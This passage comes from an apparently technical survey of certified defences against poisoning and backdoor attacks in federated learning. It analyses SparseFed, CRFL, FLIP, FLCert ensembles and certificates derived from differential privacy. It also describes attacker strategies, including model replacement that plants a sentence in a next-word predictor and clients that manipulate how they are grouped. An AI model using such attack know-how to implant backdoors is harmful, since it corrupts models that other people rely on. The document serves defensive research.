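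$$R = \Lambda\,(1 + 2sc)^{\Lambda}\,(b + 2\gamma)$$

### What the bounds come to

Panda and colleagues derive $c = 1/4$ for logistic regression, a one-layer network, on inputs between 0 and 1. On MNIST, this model has 7,850 parameters. With a cumulative learning rate of 2, the general formula gives a bound on the movement of about 7.7 million times the attackers' push. Changing only 100 coordinates per round reduces the multiplier to about 5,200, but it then applies to $b + 2\gamma$ instead of the attackers' push.

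The sparsity error can easily be the larger part. If the top $s$ coordinates miss a fraction $\omega$ of the update's $\ell_1$ norm, Panda and colleagues show that

$$\gamma = 2L\sqrt{d}\,\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$$

is large enough. In the same units, 2% of malicious clients can push by up to $0.02\,L\sqrt{d}$, where $\sqrt{d}$ converts the clipping limit, which applies to the ordinary norm, into an $\ell_1$ norm. The term $2\gamma$ therefore equals the attackers' push once sparsification misses half a percent of the update. If it misses half, the bound is about a million times $b$, and if it misses 90%, the bound is worse than with no sparsification at all. With no attackers the two runs are identical, yet the bound is still positive.

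The published formulas also come out too low at ordinary learning rates. The proof replaces the growth factor $1 + 2sc\lambda$ with $(1 + 2sc)^{\lambda}$, which is safe only if $\lambda$ is at least 1. With $s = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the first expression is 11 and the second 2.2. Working through the recurrence itself for ten rounds at 0.2, which also add up to 2, gives much larger multipliers:

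| Calculation | All 7,850 coordinates | 100 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula, $\Lambda = 2$ | 7.7 million | 5,200 |
| Recurrence, ten rounds at 0.2 | $4.5 \times 10^{22}$ | 520 million |
| Published formula, $\Lambda = 240$ | $10^{793}$ | $10^{412}$ |

The last row uses the learning rate schedule from the CIFAR experiments described below, in which the rate rises to 0.2 and falls back to zero over 2,400 rounds.

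For logistic regression, the convexity argument from CRFL's proof gives a much tighter bound. With a small enough learning rate and no sparsification, the pushes move the model a Euclidean distance of at most $\Lambda$ times the largest push, which here is twice the largest push. Only networks with several layers need the exponential bound, and Panda and colleagues give no value of $c$ for them. The gradient for one layer of such a network depends on the parameters in the other layers, so no finite constant holds unless the parameters are bounded.

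Even a small $R$ would not certify a prediction, because the theorems don't establish how far the parameters can move before an input's label changes. Panda and colleagues describe SparseFed as complementary to smoothing methods such as CRFL, which could supply that limit. By CRFL's calculation, a label that wins the vote by 0.7 to 0.1 tolerates a parameter shift of about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the noise. If the push is 0.1, the multiplier is 5,200 and the sparsity error is zero, the model could move by 520, and tolerating that shift would take noise with a standard deviation of about 650 on every parameter.

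The bound still offers a way to rank defences. Panda and colleagues concede that the radius may not be tight, but they expect a training rule with a smaller bound to be more robust in practice. This is a reasonable guess that experiments can test.

### How SparseFed did against actual attacks

The main experiments simulate cross-device training. One dataset is CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Each of 10,000 simulated devices holds five images from a single class. (The main text lists 100,000 devices, but dividing 50,000 training images into groups of five gives 10,000.) The server selects 100 devices per round, and 2% of all devices are malicious. The attackers choose 500 test images, assign each a wrong label, and train the model towards those labels throughout. All the attackers in a round send the same update, which defeats rules that look for outliers.

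The test on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer, is closer to real use. Panda and colleagues split the data from about 3,500 writers across 35,000 devices, of which 1,000 are malicious. Each round uses 35 devices, and each device takes part once. The attackers want the model to read every 7 as a 1.

The table gives the share of targeted inputs that received the attacker's label, and the $\ell_1$ distance between the attacked and clean CIFAR-10 models. Bulyan is a robust rule that selects updates by running Krum repeatedly and then takes their trimmed mean. Every defence in the table includes clipping.

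| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST | Distance, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73,000 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% | training failed | 64,000 |
| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% | training failed | 68,000 |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 31,000 |

SparseFed's model ends up closest to the clean one and has the lowest attack success, which Panda and colleagues take as confirmation of their theory. But distance and attack success match only roughly, since Bulyan's model ends up further from the clean one than the trimmed mean's, yet fewer attacks on it succeed. SparseFed's distance may also be small partly because it changes only a few thousand of the model's 6.6 million parameters per round, so the model moves less with or without an attack.

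All these percentages are success rates for particular attacks, and they vary with the set-up. In another CIFAR-10 comparison in the appendix, also with 10,000 devices and 200 attackers, the attack success rate against SparseFed is 25.6%. Panda and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows in advance which coordinates the server will change, and found that this knowledge helped very little.

The SparseFed paper also repeats the model-replacement attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues on a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts, with "people in athens are rude" as the planted sentence. The attack implanted the backdoor slightly faster under SparseFed than under clipping alone, but later honest training erased it much faster.

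On CIFAR-10 without attackers, SparseFed lowers test accuracy from 90% to 87% when the server changes 50,000 coordinates per round, and to 80% when it changes 1,000, the number given for this model in the paper's main text. Both drops are larger than the 1% maximum claimed in the introduction.

### Later proofs about a single model

In *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues return to an attack in one round and a radius that limits the trigger. Their server gives less weight to clients whose past updates closely resemble another client's, on the assumption that attackers share a goal while honest clients have different data. It combines the updates by a weighted geometric median, then clips the model and adds noise as CRFL does. The radius formula is CRFL's with the new weights. As in CRFL, it gives a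 tolerated number of malicious clients only for fixed scale factors, poisoning ratios and weights.

The weights are the weak point, as they were when Xie and colleagues combined CRFL with RFA. On loan records with 20 clients, four of them malicious, Zhou and colleagues report radii with base-10 logarithms of 4.38 for their method and 0.03 for CRFL. The radii themselves are about 24,000 and 1.06, and each is the largest for any test input. If all 90 features lie between 0 and 1, no change to a record can have a norm above 9.5, so a radius of 24,000 would cover every possible trigger.

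The same experiments show that the radius depends on how the attackers behave. It rises from about 20,000 with one attacker to 34,000 with three, although the formula would give a smaller radius for more attackers if the weights stayed fixed. Zhou and colleagues explain that more attackers produce more similar updates, which the server penalises. Attackers who made their updates look different could therefore keep more weight than the value used in the formula.

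*FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) changes what honest clients do instead of how the server averages. Each honest client uses trigger inversion, a search for the smallest pattern that makes the current model assign a given wrong label to its images. The client then trains on both its clean images and copies stamped with this pattern, all with their correct labels. At prediction time, the system rejects any input for which the model's confidence is below a threshold.

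FLIP's theorem concerns the loss on backdoored inputs, which is high when the model fits the attacker's label poorly. If every feature of the recovered trigger is within a certain distance of its true value, honest clients' extra training cannot reduce the total loss on those inputs. The proof assumes logistic regression with one honest and one malicious client, and compares a single round with and without the defence. Honest clients cannot check how close the recovered trigger is because they don't know the true one. Even if the loss doesn't fall, the model may still assign the attacker's label to every backdoored input. The theorem also doesn't establish how many malicious clients FLIP can tolerate.

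Zhang and colleagues tested FLIP on neural networks, with attackers as four of the ten clients in every round after the model had converged. FLIP cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 2% on MNIST and from 85% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 78% to 71%. Much of the drop in backdoor success came from rejecting low-confidence inputs. Without the confidence threshold, the backdoor still worked on 22% of MNIST inputs and 52% of CIFAR-10 inputs.

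More recent proofs for single models also concern loss or parameters. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far the trained model's loss can be from the best possible. The bound holds with only one honest client if the server has a trustworthy dataset of its own. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) proposes that the server add synthetic updates before applying the median or trimmed mean, and proves that training converges under attack.

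*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) returns to accumulated error, with a bound on the squared distance between the trained model and one trained on honest clients alone. For a server learning rate $\eta$ and a smoothness constant $L_1$, the bound contains the factor

$$(2 + 3\eta^2 L_1^2)^T - 1$$

It therefore at least doubles every round and exceeds $10^{30}$ after 100 rounds. The suggested remedy is to lower the learning rate as training proceeds, but the number in brackets stays above 2 no matter how small the rate becomes.

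## Training many models on groups of clients and taking a vote

Bounds on a single model grow so fast because honest clients keep computing updates from a model that the attackers have already changed. In an ensemble, each group of clients trains its own model, so a malicious client can affect only the models of the groups it belongs to. The other models are exactly the same as they would be without the attack, so the proof only requires counting the votes that malicious clients could change.

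The theorems that Cao, Jia and Gong proved in 2021, and those in FLCert, assume that a single malicious client can dictate how its group's model votes on every input. They therefore need no limit on the scale factor, the trigger or the number of rounds under attack, and no convex loss or Lipschitz constant. Any federated algorithm can train the group models, which can be deep neural networks. In the lecture slides *Secure Federated Learning*, Gong lists a bounded number of malicious clients as the only assumption.

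The server has to meet two further conditions. It must keep the groups apart, and it must make training repeatable.

### Two ways to form the groups

FLCert-D splits the $n$ clients into $N$ disjoint groups. The server assigns each client to a group by hashing the client's user ID, so a group has $k = n/N$ clients on average. FLCert-P draws $N$ groups independently, each a random set of $k$ clients, so a client may belong to several groups or to none. With 1,000 clients and 500 groups of ten, a client belongs to five groups on average. The 2021 method is FLCert-P.

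The hash depends only on a client's own ID, so the other clients stay in their groups when a client joins or leaves. Levine and Feizi impose the same condition on the hash that sorts training examples. In their setting, altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered example may hash to a different part. A client that turns malicious keeps its ID, so it still affects only one group.

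Hashing also makes the groups uneven. If 1,000 IDs fall at random into 500 groups, about 68 groups will have no clients. The model of an empty group is never trained, so its vote is meaningless, but the proof still holds. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026), a study of how grouping affects the certificates, avoids empty groups in its version of FLCert-D by placing one client in each group before hashing the rest.

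### Repeatable training and ties

The proof for disjoint groups requires that a group without attackers produce the same model in the clean and the attacked run. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because the initial parameters, the choice of clients for each round and the order of the training batches are all random. Even two clean runs can produce models that classify a borderline image differently.

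The remedy is to fix the seeds of the random number generators, so that the group's clients fully determine the trained model. For centralised training, Levine and Feizi sort each part's examples before training and use the part's number as its seed. Giving each model its own seed also makes the models' errors less alike, which improves the vote.

Each group needs its own stream of random numbers. If all groups drew from one stream in turn, an attacker who prolonged training in group 1 would change the numbers that group 2 receives, and so change group 2's model without having access to it. Phones that drop out are harder to deal with, because no seed determines when an honest user's battery runs out. The certificate therefore has to compare two runs in which the honest phones drop out at the same moments.

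Random groups make it easier to allow for randomness in training. Jia and colleagues, who proved the corresponding theorem for bagging, do so by defining a label's vote share as the probability that a model predicts it, over both the random choice of subsample and the randomness in training.

The vote also needs a fixed rule for ties. FLCert-D picks the tied label with the smaller index, so in digit classification a tie between 3 and 8 goes to 3. If the server broke ties at random, the same votes could produce different labels in the two runs.

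### Disjoint groups: half the lead

Let $N_y$ be the number of models that vote for the winning label $y$, and $N_z$ the number for a rival $z$. Each malicious client belongs to one group and can change at most one vote. It does the most damage by taking a vote from $y$ and giving it to $z$, which reduces the lead by two. After $m$ such changes the count is $N_y - m$ against $N_z + m$. The winner survives if it is still ahead, or if it is level and has the smaller index. The certified number of attackers is therefore

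$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{N_y - \max_{z \neq y}\big(N_z + \mathbf{1}[z<y]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z<y]$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that 350 of 500 models vote for the winner, 90 for the runner-up and the remaining 60 for other labels. The lead is 260. If the winner has the smaller index, 130 attackers can only force a tie at 220, which the winner takes. If the runner-up has the smaller index, the corrected lead is 259 and the certificate covers 129 attackers. Either number is about 13% of 1,000 clients. Two attackers in the same group change only one vote, so changing the result will usually take more attackers if they cannot choose their groups.

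This certificate involves no sampling and no error probability. The argument holds whichever of the two runs was the clean one, so a server that may already have trained with malicious clients can compute the certificate from the votes it has. If the certificate is 129 and at most 129 clients were malicious, the label is the one that attack-free training would have produced.

### Random groups: the share that stays clean

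For random groups, imagine training a model on every possible group of $k$ clients. Let $p_y$ and $p_z$ be the shares of these models that vote for the winner and for the runner-up. If $m$ clients are malicious, the share of groups without any of them is

$$q = \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 1,000 clients, groups of ten and 20 attackers, $q$ is 0.816. The attackers control the votes of the other 18.4% of groups. In the worst case all of these groups voted for $y$ before the attack and vote for $z$ after it. The winner's share then falls by $1-q$ and the rival's rises by the same amount, so the label cannot change as long as

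$$p_y - p_z > 2 - 2\binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For 20 attackers the lead has to exceed 0.367. The certified number of attackers is the largest $m$ that satisfies the condition.

There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to pick ten clients out of 1,000, so the server cannot train a model on every group. Instead, it trains models on $N$ randomly chosen groups and estimates the vote shares from those. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower bound on $p_y$ with confidence $1 - \alpha$. The bound is the share at which a vote count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability $\alpha$. For a unanimous vote of $N$ models that probability is $p_y^N$, so the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/N}$. With 500 models and $\alpha = 0.001$, this is 0.986. A simple upper bound on the runner-up's share is one minus the winner's lower bound, here 0.014.

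Each of these bounds has one chance in a thousand of being wrong, so about ten could be wrong among 10,000 test inputs. To keep the chance of any error to at most 0.001, the server divides $\alpha$ by the number of test inputs and uses $10^{-7}$ for each. This is valid even though the same 500 models vote on every input, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, even if the errors are related. With this smaller $\alpha$, the lower bound for a unanimous vote drops to 0.968.

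The sampling correction determines which grouping gives the larger certificates. The next table compares disjoint and random groups of ten drawn from 1,000 clients, assuming that all losing votes go to one rival label. The certificates for random groups are corrected for 10,000 test inputs. Disjoint groups certify against one more attacker than the table shows if the winning label has the smaller index.

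| Vote | Disjoint groups, 100 models | All possible groups | Random groups, 500 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 49 | 66 | 60 |
| 80% to 20% | 29 | 34 | 21 |

Random groups do better than fixed disjoint ones when the vote is unanimous, but they require training five times as many models. They do worse on the less decisive vote, because the uncertainty about the true vote shares outweighs the gain from overlapping groups. Levine and Feizi argue that, in centralised training, replacing random subsets with fixed disjoint ones hardly affects certified accuracy, and it makes the certificates exact.

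### Where the 2021 numbers come from

Cao, Jia and Gong tested the random version on MNIST with 1,000 clients, groups of ten, 500 models, $\alpha = 0.001$ and 10,000 test images. They report a certified accuracy of 88% with 20 malicious clients and zero with 61.

The theorem predicts the zero before anyone trains a model. A unanimous vote gives a lower bound of 0.9683 for the winner and an upper bound of 0.0317 for the runner-up, a lead of 0.9366. The condition requires more than 0.926 for 60 attackers and more than 0.9373 for 61. No image can be certified against 61 attackers, however easy it is, and the same limit would apply to any other dataset with these settings. It depends on the number of models as follows:

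| Models $N$ | Lower bound for a unanimous vote | Most attackers any input can be certified against |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.851 | 42 |
| 200 | 0.923 | 53 |
| 500 | 0.968 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.984 | 63 |
| All groups | 1 | 66 |

Doubling the ensemble from 500 to 1,000 models gains only three attackers, which fits Gong's remark that a moderate number of models is enough.

The 88% figure depends on the data. To be certified against 20 attackers, an image needs about 395 of the 500 votes if all the other votes go to one other label. Most MNIST images reach this level even though each model trains on the data of only ten clients, about 600 images.

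The other dataset was HAR, which contains motion-sensor recordings from 30 people's smartphones. The model sorts these into activities such as walking or sitting. Each person is a client, and the groups are pairs. Of the 435 possible pairs, 231 contain no attacker when eight people are malicious, and 210 when nine are. Because 210 is less than half, the pairs that include one of the nine attackers can outvote the rest, and no certificate is possible even with unlimited models. With 500 models, the limit is still eight attackers for any test set of up to about 7,000 inputs. Consistent with this limit, Cao, Jia and Gong report a certified accuracy of zero for nine attackers.

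### A sampled ensemble under attack

The theorem for random groups applies to a vote over all possible groups, but the deployed system has only the $N$ models that the server trained. With 60 attackers, the attackers control 46.3% of all possible groups. Among 500 random groups, they control 231 on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. In about 5% of random draws they control 250 or more, and the deployed ensemble can then give the wrong label even on an input where all clean models agree, although the theorem still holds. Because the same groups vote on every input, all such inputs would fail together.

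Certified accuracy measured on clean models is therefore not quite a lower limit on the accuracy of a 500-model ensemble under attack. The error probability of 0.001 covers only the estimate of the clean shares. To avoid relying on a bad draw, a server can compute certificates from the votes of the models it actually trained, with any attackers taking part, and refuse to answer when the lead is too small. In the example, it would not certify a vote of 269 to 231.

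Attackers who know the groups can do better still. Some clients belong to ten or more of the 500 groups by chance, and about 33 well-chosen clients are enough to contaminate half the groups. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes solving the corresponding problem in bagging by replacing random subsampling with a hash-based method that limits how many models any single example can affect. Applying the same method to user IDs would limit how many models each client can affect.

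### What "tight" means

Cao, Jia and Gong also prove that their certificate is tight, meaning that nobody can certify more attackers from the same vote shares without assuming something about the training algorithm. They prove this by constructing an algorithm for which one more attacker would succeed.

If the condition fails for some $m$, so that $p_y - p_z \le 2(1-q)$, then for any $m$ clients there is a training algorithm that lets them change the label or force a tie. Its clean models reproduce the observed shares, but the votes for $y$ go first to the groups that contain at least one of these clients. Once the clients turn malicious, all of their groups vote for $z$. If all of those groups had voted for $y$, then $y$ loses a share of $1-q$ and $z$ gains it, so $z$ at least draws level. Otherwise, $y$ had no votes outside those groups and now has none left. The theorem requires only that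 a training algorithm turn a group of clients into a model, so this algorithm is a valid counterexample.

Nobody would use such an algorithm, and a real one may well tolerate more attackers, depending on the vote. For example, an 80-to-20 vote over all groups of ten has a certificate of 34. The proof assumes that every contaminated group had voted for the winner. If those groups had instead voted 80 to 20 like the rest, the winner would survive 45 attackers. For a unanimous vote the assumption is true, and under FedAvg one client can take over its group's model, so the limit of 66 is close to what an actual attack could achieve.

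*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) considers whether voting is optimal among all possible defences. According to the conjecture, if a learner needs at least $s$ examples to classify an input correctly, then a training set of $S$ examples can tolerate only on the order of $S/s$ poisoned ones. Splitting the training set into disjoint parts of size $s$ gives $S/s$ models, and their vote can survive the corruption of nearly half of them. If the conjecture holds and the models use the most data-efficient learner available, partition-and-vote defences are within a constant factor of the best possible. That factor can still be large in practice, and the conjecture is about the number of poisoned examples rather than the number of malicious clients.

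### Getting more from the same models

The bound is tight only among proofs that use just the vote shares for one input. The server has more information than that, and three methods for poisoned training examples use it. Their proofs rely on counting the models an attacker can affect, so they should also work for clients grouped by ID.

The simplest extra information is each model's second choice. *Run-Off Election* (2023) has the models vote once on all labels and then again on the top two. Suppose that 100 models split 50, 30 and 20 between labels A, B and C. In a single vote, A's lead of 20 certifies it against at most ten attackers. If the models that chose C all prefer A to B, A wins the run-off 70 to 30, and about 20 attackers are needed to overturn that result. Attackers can also try to keep A out of the run-off by lifting both B and C above it. But if they change 16 votes, A still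 has 34 and the other two share 66, so B and C cannot both reach 34. The remaining option is to get C into the run-off in place of B, which is harder still if the models that chose B prefer A to C. With the run-off, the same models therefore certify A against at least 16 attackers.

The server can also determine which groups a particular client could have affected. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the training set into $Nd$ small parts and uses a hash to copy each part into $d$ of $Nd$ larger subsets. Each subset holds about as much data as one of $N$ disjoint parts would, but there are $d$ times as many models, and a poisoned part reaches $d$ of them. With disjoint parts, the proof must assume that each attacker affects a model that voted for the winner. With these overlapping subsets, the server can check how the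 $d$ models within an attacker's reach voted, and often some of them did not vote for the winner. If the vote is unanimous, this method gives no improvement over disjoint parts.

Chen and colleagues consider all the test inputs together. Certified accuracy lets the attacker choose the worst clients separately for each input, whereas a real attacker has to use the same ones for all of them. They therefore compute the largest number of predictions that one attack can change, by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are yes-or-no choices. The result gives the number of predictions the attack cannot change but doesn't identify them, so it is more useful for judging a system's overall accuracy than for assuring a user about a single diagnosis.

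### The FLCert experiments

Cao and colleagues evaluate FLCert on five datasets. Two are versions of MNIST, one with the digits spread evenly among the clients and one with each client's data skewed towards one digit. The others are CIFAR-10, HAR and the Reddit dataset for next-word prediction.

The best-known result is a certified accuracy of 81% for FLCert-D, using FedAvg and 500 groups, on MNIST spread evenly across 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious. Each group has two clients on average, so its model trains on about 120 images. To be certified against 100 malicious clients, an image needs a corrected lead of at least 200 votes, for instance 350 to 150. Models trained on so few images still reach this lead on 81% of test images, which shows how little data is needed to learn MNIST.

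When the groups are disjoint, adding more of them gives more votes but leaves each group with less data. A single group produces one model, which cannot be certified against even one attacker, while having as many groups as clients means that every client trains alone. FLCert-P lets the server choose the number of groups $N$ and the group size $k$ separately. Increasing $N$ only tightens the estimates. Increasing $k$ improves the individual models, which raises certified accuracy when the number of attackers $m$ is small, but it also puts attackers into more groups, so certified accuracy falls to zero at a smaller $m$.

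FLCert-P failed on CIFAR-10 and HAR. When the models are weak, the correction for sampling error greatly reduces the certificate. If 500 models trained on disjoint groups vote 300 to 200, the label is certified against at least 49 attackers. With 500 random groups and 10,000 test inputs, the same vote gives no certificate, because the winner's true share might be below one half. Ruling that out would take about 680 models with the same 60% majority. With fewer than 24 models, even a unanimous vote isn't enough, however good the models are. Random groups can still work on HAR, since Cao, Jia and Gong used them to certify predictions on it in 2021.

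CIFAR-10 is also difficult for disjoint groups, because training a useful model on it takes much more data than on MNIST. In the centralised experiments of Levine and Feizi, at least half of the test images had certificates against more than 500 inserted or deleted training images on MNIST, and against nine on CIFAR-10. Starting from pretrained parameters reduces the data needed, and Jia and colleagues found that this kind of transfer learning significantly improved the certified accuracy of bagging.

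FLCert works with any base algorithm, including robust aggregation rules, but its certificate doesn't account for their robustness. The theorem assumes that the attacker controls the vote of every group containing a malicious client, so the base algorithm affects the certificate only through the accuracy of its clean models, and robust rules often lower that accuracy. In one comparison on Gong's slides, with 100 clients and no attack, CIFAR-10 test error was 16% for FedAvg, 19% for the median, 20% for the trimmed mean and 51% for Krum. A robust rule inside the groups may still stop real attacks that the theorem assumes will succeed.

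### When each client has only some of the classes

Non-IID data affect an ensemble more than a single model. A single model eventually learns from every client, but a group of five clients may not include anyone with examples of a given class. The model trained on that group will then almost never vote for that class. The certificate remains valid, but the vote margin it depends on shrinks.

Nakada and colleagues measured this in an extreme case. They divided MNIST among 100 clients so that 20 clients have only zeros and ones, 20 have only twos and threes, and so on. They compared three ways of forming 20 groups. FLCert-D assigns clients to groups by hashing, so a group may lack some digits. Clustering puts clients with the same digits together. Their method, CARVY-FL, gives every group one client of each type. All three train the groups with SCAFFOLD, a variant of FedAvg that corrects for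 differences between clients' data.

With 50 training images per client, clustering reached an accuracy of only 27% without any attackers, because no model had learned to tell, say, a one from a two. Hashed and mixed groups were equally accurate, at about 90%, but their certificates differed greatly:

| Certified accuracy above | Most attackers, hashed groups | Most attackers, mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
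| 80% | 2 | 5 |
| 60% | 3 | 9 |
| 40% | 4 | 9 |
| 20% | 5 | 9 |

With 20 models, the vote can certify a prediction against at most nine attackers, or ten if the digit is zero, which wins every tie. So for more than 60% of the images, the mixed groups reached the limit of the method. The hashed groups' results also depended more on chance. Over ten runs, their certified accuracy at four attackers had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, whereas for mixed groups it was within about 1 point throughout. An operator who hashes the clients once cannot know beforehand whether the resulting groups will be good ones.

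Nakada and colleagues also varied the number of groups, this time with 500 images per client. The table gives the area under the curve of certified accuracy (in per cent) against $m$. This area is large when certified accuracy stays high for many attackers.

| Groups | Hashed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 47 |
| 5 | 221 | 230 |
| 10 | 335 | 419 |
| 20 | 413 | 853 |
| 25 | 372 | 706 |
| 50 | 245 | 220 |
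| 100 | 19 | 21 |

Mixing helps most at 20 groups, the largest number for which every group can still have all ten digits. At 50 groups, it does slightly worse than hashing. Each mixed group then has exactly two clients and four digits, while hashing produces some larger groups that cover more digits.

To mix the groups, the server must know which clients hold similar data. Nakada and colleagues ask every client to train for one pass over its data and send the update, and a clustering algorithm sorts the updates into types. The clustering worked in every MNIST run. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the algorithm merged several types in 2 of 40 runs, and the server then formed 25 groups instead of 20. Certified accuracy fell in those runs but stayed higher than with hashed groups.

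The larger problem is that malicious clients also send these updates, so an attacker may influence the type to which the server assigns it. This undermines the certificate, although Nakada and colleagues acknowledge it only as a disadvantage compared with hashing. The server shuffles the clients of each type and then fills the groups by taking one client from each list. If an attacker pretends to hold twos and threes instead of zeros and ones, two of the lists change, and honest clients may end up in different groups. Models in groups without any attacker then differ from those of the clean run, so one malicious client can change more than one vote. An attacker who sends an enormous update may also distort how the server clusters the other clients.

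The certified accuracies for mixed groups therefore hold only against attackers who behave honestly until the groups are fixed. In their tests with real attacks, Nakada and colleagues spread the attackers over as many groups as possible. This accounts for unfavourable placement of the attackers, but not for attackers changing how honest clients are grouped. Grouping clients by hashed ID avoids this weakness. A server could also mix the groups safely if it knew the clients' data types from a source the attackers cannot influence, such as a hospital's registered specialty.

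## Deriving the guarantee from differential privacy

An ensemble trains each of its models on only a small part of the data, whereas user-level differential privacy lets every client contribute to a single training run and still limits how much a few of them can influence it. Google and Apple have deployed private federated training in Gboard and Siri to stop anyone from learning about individual users from the model. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that the noise added for privacy also yields robustness certificates.

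An operator who already trains with differential privacy can get this guarantee without changing the training procedure. The proof holds whatever malicious clients send and however many rounds they attack in, and it covers neural networks and non-IID data. The proof uses only the two privacy parameters, so any method that achieves the same privacy with less damage to the model also gives better certificates.

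### What user-level privacy guarantees

Training involves random noise and a random choice of clients, so a set of clients $C$ determines a probability distribution over models. Write $M(C)$ for a model drawn from it. Training satisfies user-level $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two client sets $C$ and $C'$ that differ by one client, and for any set $E$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(C) \in E] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[M(C') \in E] + \delta$$

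The set $E$ might contain all models that label a certain image as a 1. With $\epsilon = 0.63$ and $\delta = 0.0029$, if 10% of training runs with one client set produce such a model, then between 5.2% and 19.1% of runs with the other client set do too.

For $m$ clients, the bound follows by changing one client at a time. Each change multiplies the probability by at most $e^\epsilon$ and adds at most $\delta$, and later changes multiply the $\delta$ terms already there. A group of $m$ clients therefore has the parameters

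$$m\epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \delta\,\frac{e^{m\epsilon} - 1}{e^{\epsilon} - 1}$$

For four clients and the values above, the factor is 12.4 instead of 1.88, and the added term is 0.038 instead of 0.0029.

### Clipping each client's update

Xie and colleagues use a standard private version of FedAvg, which they call UserDP-FedAvg. In each round the server picks $r$ clients at random, and they train on their own data as usual. As in SparseFed, the server clips every update to a length of at most $L$. It then adds up the clipped updates, adds Gaussian noise $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma L$ to every parameter, and divides by $r$:

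$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{1}{r}\Big(\sum_{i} \text{clip}(u_i, L) + z\Big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 L^2 I)$$

In the earlier example with four clients, client A sent −50.8 while the others sent +0.1, −0.2 and +0.3. With $L = 0.5$, the server cuts A's update to −0.5, and the average is −0.075. If A had honestly sent +0.4, the average would have been +0.15. The attack moves the average by 0.225, and no attack by a single client can move it by more than $2L/4 = 0.25$.

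Clipping only the average would not limit A in this way. The unclipped average is −12.65. Clipping it to −0.5 leaves a step in the direction A chose, and the step no longer reflects the honest updates. One attacker could then have as much effect as a hundred. The server would need enough noise to hide a complete reversal of the average, whereas with per-client clipping the noise only has to hide one client's share. This is why the guarantee for CRFL, which clips the whole model, requires assuming a particular scale factor for the attackers, unlike the guarantee for UserDP-FedAvg.

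The proof also avoids the growth of errors that makes SparseFed's bounds so large. Privacy accounting calculates $\epsilon$ for a whole training run one round at a time. If two runs have reached the same model, the honest clients send the same updates in both, and only the malicious clients' clipped contributions differ. The noise makes the two possible next models hard to tell apart, and the accounting adds up the small differences over the rounds. The accounting remains valid when each update depends on all earlier models, so the guarantee covers attackers who change their tactics during training. Random selection reduces $\epsilon$ further, because a client contributes only to the rounds for which the server picks it.

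The server must see individual updates to clip them, so Xie and colleagues assume a trusted server. They also suggest combining private training with robust aggregation, arguing that further processing of a private result cannot weaken its privacy. This holds for anything the server does after adding noise, but a rule such as Krum selects among the updates before the server adds noise. One client may influence which update is selected, so combining such a rule with private training needs its own privacy analysis.

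### From privacy to a number of attackers

Let $F_A$ be the confidence that the model assigns to the leading label for an input, averaged over all possible training runs, and let $F_B$ be the same for the runner-up. The system predicts the label with the highest average confidence. Averages obey the same inequality as probabilities. One malicious client can therefore reduce $F_A$ to no less than $(F_A - \delta)/e^\epsilon$ and raise $F_B$ to no more than $e^\epsilon F_B + \delta$. The leader stays ahead if

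$$F_A > e^{2\epsilon} F_B + (1 + e^{\epsilon})\,\delta$$

With $\epsilon = 0.6298$, $\delta = 0.0029$ and only two labels, $F_A$ has to exceed 78%.

For $m$ attackers, the group parameters replace $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. Solving for $m$ shows that the label stays the same for every $m < K$, where

$$K = \frac{1}{2\epsilon} \ln \frac{F_A (e^{\epsilon} - 1) + \delta}{F_B (e^{\epsilon} - 1) + \delta}$$

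Confidences of 0.95 and 0.05 give

$$K = \frac{1}{1.26} \ln \frac{0.95 \times 0.877 + 0.0029}{0.05 \times 0.877 + 0.0029} = \frac{\ln 17.9}{1.26} \approx 2.3$$

so the certified number of attackers is two. Even with confidences of 1 and 0, $K$ is only about 4.5, because $\delta$ keeps the denominator above zero. This agrees with the maximum of about four that Xie and colleagues report for 200 clients and two MNIST digits. To be certified against four attackers, an image needs an average confidence above 99.7%.

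The inequality holds in both directions, so a server can calculate $K$ from models that attackers may already have influenced. However, the certificate applies to the label with the highest average confidence, not to the predictions of a single private model like the one an operator would send to phones. Estimating the averages means repeating the whole training, 1,000 times in the main experiments, which takes computing time and weakens the privacy guarantee. By the simplest accounting, 1,000 runs at $\epsilon = 0.63$ have a combined $\epsilon$ of 630, which gives no meaningful privacy if the operator releases all the models or their average. An operator who already trains privately therefore gets the bound on the distribution of models without further training, but needs the repeated runs to certify predictions.

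### Why more privacy helps and then hurts

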